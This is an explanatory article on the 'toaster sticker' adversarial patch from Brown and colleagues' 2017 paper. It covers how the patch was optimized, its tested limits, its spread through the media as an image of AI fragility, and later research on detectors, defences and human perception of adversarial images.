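# The toaster sticker: how one adversarial patch became a popular image of AI fragility

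## What is the toaster sticker, and how does it work?

The toaster sticker is a brightly coloured printed circle that makes certain image-recognition programs label a photograph "toaster" when it shows something else. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated it with two photographs of a tabletop. The first shows a banana and a notebook, and a program called VGG16 labels it "banana" with 97% confidence. For the second, the researchers put the sticker on the table, and VGG16 labels the picture "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana is still in plain view.

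VGG16 is an image classifier, a program that scores each label on a fixed list and assigns one label to the whole picture. Its list of 1,000 labels, which includes "banana" and "toaster", comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Several were well known by 2017. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy had altered a photograph of a panda by adding noise too faint for a person to see, and a classifier labelled the result "gibbon". Anish Athalye and colleagues had 3D-printed a turtle with subtly altered colouring that a classifier labelled "rifle" from different angles. Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had made stop signs that classifiers mislabelled, by printing a poster that looked like a stop sign or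 by putting stickers on the sign.

Each of these attacks started with one particular thing and altered it. Even a pair of printed glasses that could make face-recognition software mistake the wearer for any chosen person had to be tailored to one attacker's face. The toaster sticker is an adversarial patch, a different type of attack confined to one visible region that anybody can print and place in many scenes. Its makers did not need to know what else would be in the picture, and they did not try to hide the sticker.

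All five authors worked at Google. Tom Brown was in Google Brain, the company's AI research group, where he worked with Goodfellow's team on attacks and defences. According to The Org's *Tom Brown*, he later led the engineering of the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. The paper credits Dandelion Mané with a contribution equal to Brown's. The other three were Aurko Roy, Martín Abadi and Justin Gilmer. Abadi was already well known for work on computer security. Quanta Magazine's *Google Researcher, Long Out of Math, Cracks Devilish Problem About Sets* (2023) describes how Gilmer, who had left pure mathematics after a doctorate in 2015, returned to it on nights and weekends in 2022 and made the first big advance on an old problem about sets.

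*Adversarial Patch* first appeared on 8 December 2017 at the Machine Learning and Computer Security workshop at NeurIPS, then called NIPS. A somewhat different version followed on 27 December on arXiv, a public server for research papers. The arXiv abstract links to code for reproducing the results.

### Making the patch

"Adversarial Patch" adapts an older method. In that method, an attacker takes a photograph $x$ and searches for an altered version $\widehat{x}$ that maximizes the classifier's probability for the target class, the label the attacker wants. The constraint $\|x-\widehat{x}\|_{\infty}\leq\varepsilon$ keeps every colour value within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the original. This can hide the attack very well, but the attacker must be able to alter the photograph and must repeat the search for each new one.

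Brown and colleagues dropped the limit on how much a pixel may change and limited instead where the changes may be. Outside the patch nothing changes. Inside it, every pixel may take any colour at all. A mask, which is a grid of ones and zeros marking the pixels that belong to the patch, fixes the shape. The procedure then runs like this:

1. Pick a random photograph from a training set.
2. Rotate the patch and change its size at random, then paste it over a random spot in the photograph.
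3. Run the combined picture through the classifier and read off the probability of "toaster".
4. Work out, for each pixel of the patch, which small change of colour would raise that probability, and shift all the pixels slightly in those directions.

The attacker then repeats the steps with new photographs and new positions until the patch stops improving. Step 4 is gradient descent, the same technique that engineers use to train neural networks, but here it changes the pixels of the patch while the classifier stays fixed. To calculate how to change each pixel, the attacker needs access to the classifier's inner workings. Researchers call an attack with that access white-box, and an attack without it black-box.

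In symbols, the patch that the authors were looking for is

$$\widehat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{l \sim L,\; t \sim T,\; x \sim X}\,\bigl[\,\log \Pr\bigl(\widehat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\bigr)\,\bigr]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $A(p, x, l, t)$ is the picture produced by applying the transformation $t$ (a rotation or a change of size) to the patch $p$ and pasting the result on the image $x$ at the location $l$. $\log \Pr(\widehat{y} \mid \ldots)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class $\widehat{y}$, here "toaster", when it receives the pasted picture. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of this logarithm over images drawn from a training set $X$, transformations drawn from a range $T$, and locations drawn from a range $L$. $\arg\max_p$ means "the patch for which this average is highest", and $\widehat{p}$ is that patch. Gradient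 descent finds a good patch, but not necessarily the best one.

The logarithm in the formula pushes the search towards a patch that works more or less everywhere, because near-total failure on some backgrounds lowers the score sharply. If one patch gets a 50% probability of "toaster" on every picture, and another gets 99% on half the pictures and 1% on the rest, the plain average is 50% for both. But the average of the natural logarithms is about −0.7 for the first patch and −2.3 for the second, so the first scores much higher.

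The averaging over rotations and sizes comes from Athalye and colleagues, who developed it for objects like the turtle and called it Expectation over Transformation. It addresses a weakness of earlier attacks, which could fail when the image was rotated. Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* gives the example of a doctored picture of a cat that a classifier labelled "guacamole" when it was upright and "cat" when it was turned sideways. Brown told the magazine that the toaster patch was harder to produce because the team had to train it in "a wide variety of simulated scenes" and find one patch that worked in all of them. Other researchers had already found disturbances that worked on any picture, but those changed every pixel, so nobody could print one and lay it on a table.

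### Why it is so garish

The formula doesn't require bright colours or any resemblance to a toaster. In the same e-mail to Scientific American, Brown explained that the patch controls only the pixels inside its small circle, and that the best way to fool the classifiers turned out to be "to become very salient", or stand out. A traditional attack changes all the pixels a little, whereas with the patch, Brown wrote, "we change a few pixels by a large amount."

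VGG16 takes in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in all. A patch that covers 10% of the picture has about 5,018 of them. A circle of that area has a radius of $\sqrt{5018/\pi} \approx 40$ pixels, so it is about 80 pixels wide, a little over a third of the width of the picture. The other 90% of the picture, including the banana, goes into the classifier unchanged, so the patch has to outweigh any evidence for "banana" there.

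Whether the finished patch looks like a toaster is partly subjective. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as not looking like a real object. Scientific American called it "a psychedelic toaster", and Brown and colleagues wrote in the workshop version of their paper that the patch "sometimes resembles the target class". The resemblance has some basis, since the sticker looks shiny, rounded and slotted. Those features came from the search rather than from a human designer, presumably because such shapes and textures raise the "toaster" score in the classifiers that Brown and colleagues used.

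### What "99% confidence" means

The percentages in the demonstration, which people report as "confidence", are easy to misread. An image classifier computes a raw score for each of 1,000 labels, raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total so that the percentages add up to 100%.

Suppose that "toaster" and "banana" share nearly all the probability between them, and that the raw score for "toaster" is higher by an amount $d$. The probability of "toaster" is then

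$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

With no gap, this gives 50%. With a gap of 4.6, it gives 99%, because $e^{4.6}$ is about 99 and 99/(99 + 1) is 99%. Only the gap matters, so raw scores of 20 and 15.4 give the same result as 3 and −1.6. If all 999 other labels were tied in second place, "toaster" would need a lead of about 11.5 to reach 99%.

So "99% confidence" measures how far one label is ahead of the others on the list. It does not measure certainty, and it does not mean that 99 out of 100 pictures with this score contain a toaster. In the two-label simplification, the sticker changed the gap between the raw scores by about 8, from 3.5 in favour of "banana" to 4.6 in favour of "toaster". That is a large change, but it looks more dramatic when expressed as a move from 97% "banana" to 99% "toaster".

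### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from digital tests, which are less open to luck than one photograph of a banana. Brown and colleagues used a computer to paste patches into ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested them on five ImageNet classifiers (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19). For each patch size, they put the patch at a random place in each of 400 random test images and counted how often the classifier gave the target label. With 400 images, chance alone can move a success rate near 50% by about five percentage points either way, so the curves can show large differences but not small ones.

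They compared four things:

| What they pasted in | How they made it | What they tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| White-box patch, single model | Trained on one classifier | The same classifier |
| White-box patch, ensemble | One patch trained on all five classifiers together | All five, with the success rates averaged |
| Black-box patch | Trained on four classifiers | The fifth, which they had not used in training |
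| Control | A picture of a real toaster | The same kind of test images |

The picture of a toaster is a clever control. A patch placed at random will sometimes cover the main object in the photograph, and a big enough patch will do so often. The toaster picture covers just as much and also shows an actual toaster, yet it did relatively poorly, and the paper describes its patches as "far more effective". According to a blog summary also titled *Adversarial patch*, the paper's plot shows that the white-box patches were already very successful at 10% of the image size, which is the 80-pixel circle worked out above.

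The black-box patch matters most to anybody worried about real attackers, who would seldom have access to the inner workings of the system they want to fool. It tests transfer, which is the success of an adversarial example against a model it was not made for. The patch did transfer, but it had to be fairly large to work reliably. "Adversarial Patch" notes that attacks with easier goals need far less room. In another group's work, changing one pixel in a 32-by-32-pixel picture was enough to fool a classifier on most images, but the attacker tailored the change to each image and any wrong label counted as a success. The unseen classifier in the black-box test was also similar to the others. All five share the ImageNet labels, and VGG16 and VGG19 have nearly the same design with a different number of layers.

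*Adversarial patch* also tests disguised versions, which were pulled towards a tie-dye pattern during training and cut to the shape of a peace sign so that a passer-by might take them for decoration. The paper reports that these patches kept much of their effectiveness, though they work well mainly at larger sizes and no longer look anything like a toaster.

In the final, physical test, the researchers printed the patch on a standard colour printer and placed it in various real scenes, including the banana tabletop. The evidence here is much thinner. The paper provides only the pair of photographs and a link to a video, with no success rate. The famous pair is also a white-box result, because the researchers trained the printed sticker on all five classifiers together, including VGG16, the one used in the photographs. The pair therefore shows that a patch can still work after being printed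 and photographed under real lighting, but not that it works on a classifier its makers have never had access to.

### The limits the authors stated

"Adversarial Patch" reports one test of the printed sticker on Demitasse, an image-recognition phone app from another company. This was a hard test because it was both black-box and physical. The sticker worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture, more than it does in the banana photograph. The paper suggests one possible reason, which is that the sticker's colours had not been adjusted to suit a printer, as those of the face-recognition glasses had.

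The second limit is the sticker's angle. According to the caption under the printable sticker at the end of the paper, it works best within 20 degrees of upright. That is narrower than the "any orientation" claimed in some press accounts, and it fits the method, since the average in the formula covers only rotations in the range $T$. A patch may still work at an angle outside that range, but the training did not select for that.

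These limits don't quite fit the paper's summary, which describes a patch that fools classifiers "regardless of the scale or location". The digital tests support the claim about location, but their success rates depend heavily on the patch's size. A fair short description is that the sticker works well on the classifiers it was trained on, when it is roughly upright and fairly large, and less well as conditions move away from these.

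Brown and colleagues' main point was that an attacker does not have to be subtle, and this holds even if the sticker does not work everywhere. Much of the research on defences up to then had tried to make classifiers resist changes too small for a person to notice. In the workshop version, Brown and colleagues imagined an airport system that scans for weapons and laptops, where a patch on an object might get it through even though any human guard could see the patch. In the arXiv version, they argued that many systems run with no person checking each input, and that people who did notice a patch might "view it as a form of art".

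"Adversarial Patch" did not test a patch against any classifier with built-in defences against small perturbations. The first version called existing defences "unlikely to work" against changes this large, and the second softened this to "may not be robust". Both versions conclude that "focusing only on defending against small perturbations is insufficient", because a large change in one small part of a picture can break a classifier too.

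## How did the picture spread, and what was it used to say?

News stories about the sticker began in early January 2018, within two weeks of the arXiv version of the paper. BBC News ran one under the headline "Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech", and The Register also published one. The technology and pop-culture blog Geeks Are Sexy (2018) covered the sticker on 5 January, and Boing Boing published *Adversarial patches* (2018) on 8 January.

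Some of this coverage was second- or third-hand. Gizmodo credited the BBC, and Uproxx's *You Can Trick Neural Networks With A Sticker* credited Gizmodo and arXiv. Biometric Update's *Google researchers create universal adversarial image patches to defeat AI object recognition* took its security warnings from The Verge.

Scientific American published its article the same week that Microsoft and Alibaba announced their systems had beaten people on a reading-comprehension test. In it, Dana Smith contrasted that news with the toaster sticker, presenting the sticker as a sign that such systems are more fragile than their scores suggest.

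### From news story to stock example

By September 2018 the toaster had become a background example. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* (2018) is about a different experiment, in which researchers pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and a vision system began to mislabel or overlook the furniture. The article mentions the toaster in one sentence, alongside the 3D-printed turtle, as earlier examples of such tricks.

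The science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop opened a 2019 feature on deep learning with the example of a banana misidentified as a "toaster". The feature appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and the blog post *On the Limits of Deep Learning* (2019) reproduces its opening. Waldrop used the example to show how far AI, including deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), was from human abilities. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique, who at first thought adversarial examples were "just an annoyance" but later considered them "probably quite profound".

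Waldrop also complained that deep learning needs thousands of examples where a child needs one or two, that its decisions are hard to explain to someone denied a bank loan, and that it lacks common sense. The sticker is direct evidence only for his first complaint, that people can deliberately fool these systems, but as the opening image it stood for all of them.

Later in 2019, the German weekly Die Zeit printed *Ist das wirklich ein Toaster?* ("Is that really a toaster?"; Schmitt, 2019). Schmitt called the toaster experiment well known among computer scientists and said that such examples circulate among specialists partly because they are funny. The fun stops, he wrote, with the altered stop sign and the turtle. He used the toaster to lead into his main news, a patch from a group in Tübingen that disrupted software for tracking movement in video. The patch covered less than 1% of the picture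 and took about four hours to compute, and the group had sent it to carmakers' suppliers and other manufacturers well before publishing. Saxony's online education portal holds a copy of the article as course material.

The picture also appeared that year in Marcus and Davis's book *Rebooting AI*. Page 59 has three images from the experiment: the sticker alone, the banana that the classifier labelled correctly, and the banana with the sticker. The neighbouring examples, including a baseball that a classifier labelled "espresso" and a school bus that another labelled "snowplow", have at most one picture each.

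Teachers of machine learning also used the patch as an example. KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019) used the video of the banana in a tutorial. The *Adversarial Examples* chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning has a section headed "Everything is a toaster: Adversarial patch". Molnar calls the method one of his favourites and adds, "Brilliant work!" He published the book under a licence that lets others reuse it, and eCampusOntario's *Adversarial Example in Physical World*, part of a 2025 textbook by Bestan Maaroof, reprints the section under almost the same heading, including Molnar's first-person praise.

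The picture is harder to trace in conference talks. AI Village's *Adversarial Stickers*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, is about this method. Its rough, machine-made transcript mentions the panda and the stop sign but not the toaster or the banana, so it provides no evidence that the picture was on a slide.

The toaster's fame also has limits. The title of *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, a 2023 book on attacks against AI, refers to the sticker on the stop sign, not the toaster patch. The stop-sign sticker went on display at the Science Museum in London and later entered its permanent collection. The chapter *Subtle, Specific, and Ever-Present* names the panda as the only other attack that "similarly gripped the imagination" of people in AI.

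### Why people passed it on

Schmitt remarked that the examples are funny, but nobody else in this coverage tried to explain the sticker's popularity. The stories still give a fair idea of what attracted their writers.

One attraction of the toaster sticker is that people can follow the whole trick without knowing what a gradient is. The two panda photographs look identical, so readers have to take it on trust that something has changed. After showing the pair, the chapter in *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* reassures them, "No, we are not crazy." In the toaster example, anyone can see that the banana is still a banana and that a sticker has been added. In the video, a hand brings the sticker into view and the label changes. According to KDnuggets, the video also shows that a printed picture of an ordinary toaster does not have the same effect.

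The choice of "toaster" helped too. Brown and colleagues could have aimed for any of the 1,000 labels, and most of them would have been less funny. The trade association for British appliance makers, AMDEA, would hardly have reported on a sticker that produced the label "conch shell". It ran the toaster in what it called an occasional series on "(safe) alternative uses for domestic appliances". Uproxx even found a joke in the runner-up labels, and liked "the part of the neural network that kept seeing spaghetti". (The ImageNet list includes "spaghetti squash", which is probably what the writer had noticed.)

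Readers could also try the sticker themselves, because Brown and colleagues put a printable copy at the end of the paper and invited "curious readers" to print it. The Verge's *These stickers make computer vision software hallucinate things that aren’t there* (2018) told its readers that they could do this at home. Both The Verge and Gizmodo also repeated the researchers' quotable lines that people might take a patch for "a form of art" and that an attacker need not know the "type of classifier being attacked". Neither article mentioned the phone app on which the printed sticker worked only at a larger size.

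The comments under the Boing Boing post are a small sample of the jokes the picture inspired. One reader wrote "I'm a little toast bot…", after the nursery song about a teapot. Another adapted the old saying about fooling people to "You can fool some of the AIs some of the time…" A third imagined a headline from 2025 about "Toaster-Perpetrated Terrorism", with a lobby group called BananaPAC celebrating. A fourth played the part of the classifier and wrote "All I see is a toaster, This article is just plain weird." Readers could understand all of these jokes from the picture alone, without knowing how the sticker works.

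One commenter wondered whether a patch on street signs could turn every road into a 10 mph zone or an autobahn. Another asked when the Boing Boing shop would sell T-shirts with such designs, and someone replied that a William Gibson novel had already used the idea. Sven Cattell, the speaker at AI Village, had spent about two months trying to make adversarial patches for T-shirts, but none performed as the paper had led him to expect. On very small pictures, his patch had to cover about 40% of the image, and on ImageNet photographs it succeeded only about 10% of the time.

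Cattell, a data scientist with a doctorate in mathematics, acknowledged that he might have made a mistake. He was also attempting the harder, black-box version of the attack, so his result does not contradict the banana photograph, where the researchers had trained the sticker on the classifier it fooled. But it does complicate the idea that anybody can carry out the attack at home. Printing the existing sticker takes a minute, but Cattell failed to make a new one that worked on an unfamiliar classifier.

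### Comfort and alarm

Writers drew opposite lessons from the photograph, and some found it reassuring about robots. AMDEA concluded that robots might be further from replacing people than some commentators suggest. Aberdeen, a market-research firm, told readers who feared a takeover by self-aware machines that "they can be foiled by a Grateful Dead sticker", a reference to the rock band known for its psychedelic artwork. It added that Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, "isn't ready for rollout just yet". Smith's article in Scientific American ends similarly. Gary Marcus, co-author of *Rebooting AI*, had told her that AI needs a different design, one built for explanation as well as pattern recognition. Until then, she wrote, "our jobs are safe—at least for awhile."

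Others treated the sticker as a warning. The Verge asked readers to imagine a patch by the motorway that makes a car detect a stop sign, or a sticker that hides its wearer from AI surveillance. Uproxx mentioned self-driving cars in its headline and wrote that somebody must deal with this weakness "if we're going to let A.I. drive our cars". Gizmodo pictured "thousands of pounds of metal rolling down the highway" that "can only see toasters".

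Both lessons start from the premise that machine vision is easy to fool, so they are less opposed than they look. They differ because writers have different jobs in mind for the machine. Its weakness is comforting if the machine is an enemy or a rival for somebody's job, but dangerous if it is already driving the car or checking the luggage.

That may be why several writers drew both lessons at once. Aberdeen's article follows its joke about Skynet with a worry about screening for contraband at airports. Smith called the possible consequences "deadly serious" a few paragraphs before saying that jobs were safe. Uproxx worried about cars, then recommended the stickers as protection for "when the metal ones come for you (and they will)". The surveillance example in The Verge can also support either lesson, since a sticker that hides people from cameras threatens the police and helps anyone who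 dislikes being watched.

The Verge ran the most careful of the early stories. It called the work "a neat step forward" rather than a breakthrough, and told readers not to worry yet, because patches take effort to make and usually require access to the target system's code. The writer was concerned that attacks were "slowly getting more flexible and effective over time". Biometric Update repeated both the caveat and the concern, while Gizmodo and Uproxx left out the caveat.

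### What changed in the retelling

Retellings most often change what the classifier got wrong. VGG16 gave one label to a whole photograph, which contained a banana, a table and a shiny disc with some of the features of a toaster. Many retellings say it mistook the banana for a toaster. The Verge described "a sticker that turns a banana into a toaster", Marcus and Davis captioned their picture "A banana with sticker, misidentified as a toaster", and AMDEA wrote that the software misidentifies "nearby objects". Some pages include both the loose version and the exact one. The line under Scientific American's headline describes a banana "identified mistakenly as a toaster", while the caption correctly applies the label to "the content of the picture". Molnar wrote that the sticker makes objects "look like toasters" to a classifier, but described the error correctly in his caption.

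VGG16 had to choose one label for a picture that contained both a banana and a toaster-like sticker, and it chose the toaster. The loose version, that a program confused a banana with a toaster, makes the mistake seem stranger than it was, because the two objects have nothing in common. Brown and colleagues predicted that an object detector, which finds and labels several things in one picture, would label the sticker "toaster" and that the sticker would not affect the rest of the scene. Gizmodo quoted that prediction in full, two paragraphs before its warning about cars that can see only toasters.

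A second error is about where the pattern came from. The look of the sticker came from the classifiers, and the photographs used in the procedure were only backgrounds. Geeks Are Sexy, however, reported that the researchers "took hundreds of photos of a particular object" and combined the signals that an AI system looks for, and the BBC gave a similar account of hundreds of toaster photographs. These accounts are partly true, because the classifiers had learned what to count as a toaster from labelled photographs of toasters. But they suggest that the sticker is a sort of average toaster, which would not explain why it beats a picture of a real one. AMDEA's explanation, that the sticker looks "more lifelike" than the real object, is further off, because the sticker does not look lifelike and its advantage is that it stands out more to the classifier.

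Waldrop wrote that the sticker was "digitally pasted in one corner of the image", a mistake that makes the demonstration seem less impressive than it was. His description fits the digital tests, but the famous photograph shows a printed sticker on a real table, and much of the point was that the sticker still worked after being printed and photographed. Schmitt, who described the hand in the video, got this right.

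Smith referred to a "Google image-recognition system", and Uproxx to "Google's VGG16 neural network". The researchers worked at Google, but VGG16 came from the University of Oxford. The mistake is understandable, because two of the other classifiers tested, Inception-v3 and Xception, did come from Google. But it turns a story about researchers examining a widely used research model into one about a company whose own product fails to recognize images.

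Scientific American also said that the sticker works "in any lighting or orientation", although the paper's caption gives a 20-degree limit. The mistake is partly the paper's fault, because its introduction describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the lighting or camera angle, and the rotation limit appears only in the appendix. Cattell had read the paper the same way as Smith, then found from the published code that the researchers had rotated the patch by only about 15 degrees in either direction. When he allowed rotations of up to 90 degrees, his own patches stopped working.

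Gizmodo made the oddest changes. Its first story praised the attack for "how inconspicuous it is", although the patch is a psychedelic disc that works by standing out. A few months later, another Gizmodo story mentioned the toaster as background, just after saying that "a single misplaced pixel" had made an AI mistake a turtle for a rifle in an experiment by Japanese researchers. That combined two experiments, one group's single-pixel work on small pictures and the turtle work by students at MIT.

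## Does the sticker show that machines see badly?

Gary Marcus thought the sticker showed something close to bad eyesight in machines. He told Scientific American that systems like VGG16 fall for such tricks because "the machine doesn't understand the scene as a whole". In his view, a deep-learning system can name the breed of a dog in a new photograph without knowing that the person should be walking the dog rather than the other way around.

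Brown and colleagues offered the narrower explanation that a photograph may contain several things but only one label counts as correct, so a classifier has to learn to find the most "salient" item, and the sticker is much more salient than a banana. By this explanation, much of the error comes from the task. The sticker may also be close to a picture of a toaster, which would make "toaster" a more reasonable answer.

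All of these could be partly true. They differ in what they predict when a program can name several objects, and in what they imply about people who look at the sticker. Later experiments provide evidence on both.

### One label per photograph

According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers of the ImageNet competition gave each photograph only one label because labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have been too expensive. A picture of a strawberry and an apple might be labelled only "strawberry". To make up for this, they let a program submit five labels and counted it as correct if the official one was among them. If the official label was "banana", a program that answered "toaster" first and "banana" second would have been counted as correct.

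It is less clear that the official label goes to the most salient object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found two or more objects from the ImageNet classes in over a fifth of the photographs. For 650 of 2,156 such photographs, most annotators chose a main object other than the officially labelled one. Classifiers still gave the official label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random, possibly because they had learned the collection's biases. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) traces the label mostly to the search query used to find the photograph, which may have little to do with what stands out in it.

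So an ImageNet classifier learns to guess which object the dataset's label names, and how conspicuous an object is matters only in part. Brown and colleagues' explanation still holds, because the classifier has to choose one label. But "salient" then has to mean "producing a high score in the classifier" rather than "eye-catching", and this leaves unexplained why a small printed disc can score so high.

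People also notice patches of this type. Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020), in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, collected 102 answer sheets from people who looked for artificial patches in photographs. Participants reported a patch in 93.63% of the pictures with a patch of Google's type, and in 12.15% of the untouched pictures. The test measured whether people noticed a patch, not whether they saw a toaster in it.

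### When a program can name several objects

An object detector can label the banana and the sticker separately. If patches worked only because a classifier must give each image a single label, they should have much less effect on a detector. Brown and colleagues therefore expected a detector to label the sticker "toaster" without changing its labels for other objects.

In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) put Google's toaster patch into a picture and ran the detector Faster R-CNN on it. The detector still recognized all the other objects. This fits the prediction, but it is a single example. It also doesn't show whether a detector would call the sticker a toaster, because "toaster" is not among the 20 classes in the dataset they used for their detectors.

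They then trained new patches against the detectors themselves. One was a 20-by-20-pixel square with the target label "tv", placed in the top left corner of the picture. In their examples, Faster R-CNN detected only a television, in that corner. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more labelled objects and falls with false alarms, dropped from 75.1 to 0.98.

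Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that Liu and colleagues had obtained this result with patches that could not exist on paper or on a screen, because their colours fell outside the range that a real picture can have. Lee and Kolter repeated the method with valid colours on another detector, YOLOv3. At the confidence setting normally used for live video, the detector's score fell only from 40.9 to 26.8. It often recognized the patch with high confidence and went on finding the other objects, which is nearly what Brown and colleagues had predicted for the toaster.

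But Lee and Kolter also had a stronger method, which dropped the target label and trained the patch only to make the detector wrong about the real objects. This lowered the score to 7.2. When they printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam, it stopped YOLOv3 from reporting objects that the patch did not touch. It had less effect on distant objects, and it failed on objects that the detector had found with enough confidence.

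The prediction was about a patch made for classifiers with the target "toaster", whereas the detector patches were trained on detectors to suppress the rest of the picture. Their success therefore does not show that the toaster sticker would have done the same. It does show that it would be wrong to conclude from the prediction that patches threaten only programs limited to one label.

Lee and Kolter accepted a modest version of the one-label explanation. They wrote that the original attack relies "to some extent" on putting a "deep net toaster" into the picture, something the network classifies as a toaster whether or not it looks like one to a person. Their own detector, YOLOv3, had a "toaster" label but would have been a poor test of this explanation, because at the setting for live video it scored 0 on real toasters even without a patch.

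Brown and colleagues made the same prediction for segmentation programs, which label each pixel to divide a picture into regions. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes tests by Nesti and colleagues on driving scenes, in which patches lowered the programs' accuracy but did not easily corrupt their output. This result is a little closer to what Brown and colleagues expected, although these patches were not toasters either.

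### Would understanding the scene help?

Marcus claims that these programs do not grasp whole scenes and that this is why the sticker works. The first claim has good support. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that collects evidence from small squares of a picture and ignores how the squares are arranged. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, the right label was among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. A program can evidently do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of a picture's parts, and Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary networks use much the same strategy.

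The second claim is more doubtful. *PatchGuard* (2020) attributes the success of patch attacks to two features of conventional networks. Each internal measurement draws on a large area of the picture, so one patch can corrupt many measurements, and the network combines them in a way that lets the corrupted ones dominate. The proposed defence uses measurements of smaller areas and masks the suspicious ones. The network then has less of the scene to work with at each point, but it is provably harder to fool.

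Such defences are still partial. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tests one that runs a classifier on many partly masked copies of a picture. For patches covering 2.4% of the picture, the defence guaranteed a correct answer on 53.5% of the test images with one network and 60.0% with another. Training the networks to cope with masking had raised these figures from 1.7% and 4.8%.

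Using more of the scene can even make a program easier to attack. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put patches in the corner of a picture to make a detector miss one chosen category of object. The patches covered less than 6% of the picture and did not overlap those objects, but the detector's average score fell from 76.85 to 56.24. The researchers excluded false alarms at the patch from the calculation, so the fall reflects real objects that the detector no longer found. They attributed this to the detector's use of an object's surroundings to help identify it, and training it to rely less on surroundings made it more robust.

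Marcus could fairly reply that a learned association between cars and roads is not understanding. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) also provides some evidence that checking the scene helps. It describes a method that detects attacks by looking for objects that do not fit with their neighbours, and the method generally worked better when there were more objects to compare.

Marcus's best example is probably the elephant, not the toaster. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut ordinary objects out of photographs and pasted them into others. They did not optimize the objects to fool the detectors, which were free to name everything in the picture. As they moved an elephant around a living room, the detector stopped recognizing a cup and a book, and at one point relabelled a chair as a couch. Marcus told Quanta Magazine, which covered the study, that it was a reminder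 that "'deep learning' isn't really that deep".

In a wider test on 29 pictures, the pasted object noticeably disturbed the other detections in 20.6% of positions. That figure fell to 4.5% when Rosenfeld and colleagues counted only cases where the pasted object covered none of the original ones, so much of the disturbance came from overlap. Still, neither an attacker nor the one-label rule can explain these errors, which makes them better evidence for Marcus than the banana photograph is. They also cast doubt on Brown and colleagues' expectation that a toaster patch would leave the rest of a detector's results unchanged, since even an ordinary picture of an elephant sometimes changes them.

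### How much of a toaster is it?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reprinted the sticker in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, called it the "adversarial toaster" and remarked that its features seem toaster-like. They noted that adversarial examples sometimes look more meaningful to people when optimized for many viewpoints or many models, and the sticker was optimized for both. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) suggests a reason. Image changes computed from one network contain a lot of noise specific to that network, and averaging the changes from several networks brought out recognizable shapes, such as a frog.

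Elsayed and colleagues warned that such a resemblance may mean either that an adversarial example is getting closer to fooling people or that it is getting closer to being a real example of the target class, which would make the classifier's answer less of a mistake. Choosing between these explanations requires deciding on the correct label for a picture that is not a photograph of any real object, which they considered difficult.

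The control test in the original paper rules out the simplest version of the second idea, that the sticker worked just by being a picture of a toaster. If that were true, a picture of a real toaster should have worked about as well, but it did much worse. The resemblance may still matter. The sticker may contain the features that classifiers associate with toasters in a stronger form than any real toaster does, perhaps mixed with patterns that mean nothing to a person, and the control test cannot separate the effects of the two.

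Elsayed and colleagues compared adversarial examples to supernormal stimuli, exaggerated signals that animals respond to more strongly than to the real thing. A cuckoo chick's begging calls and display lead birds of other species to feed it in preference to their own young. If the sticker works in a similar way, it triggers the "toaster" label more strongly than a real toaster does because it exaggerates the features the classifier uses to recognize toasters.

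None of the main human studies of adversarial images tested the toaster sticker. Elsayed and colleagues used photographs of animals and vegetables with faint changes across the whole image. Their 38 subjects saw each one for about 65 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean ones or ones with the same alterations turned upside down. When neither label was right, more than half of their choices matched the label that the alteration was meant to produce. With longer to look, they could still see the true class of most pictures.

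Later work at Google DeepMind removed the time limit. In one experiment from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed 389 people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. No colour value was changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. People picked the copy altered towards the category in the question on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that was not used to make the pictures picked that copy on 85.3%. Participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, according to Elsayed and Mozer (2024) in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*.

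Small changes to an image can sometimes affect people more strongly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) designed such changes using networks hardened against adversarial examples. These changes strongly disrupted people's judgements and could push them towards a chosen category. Similarly small changes designed with standard networks had little effect on people's judgements.

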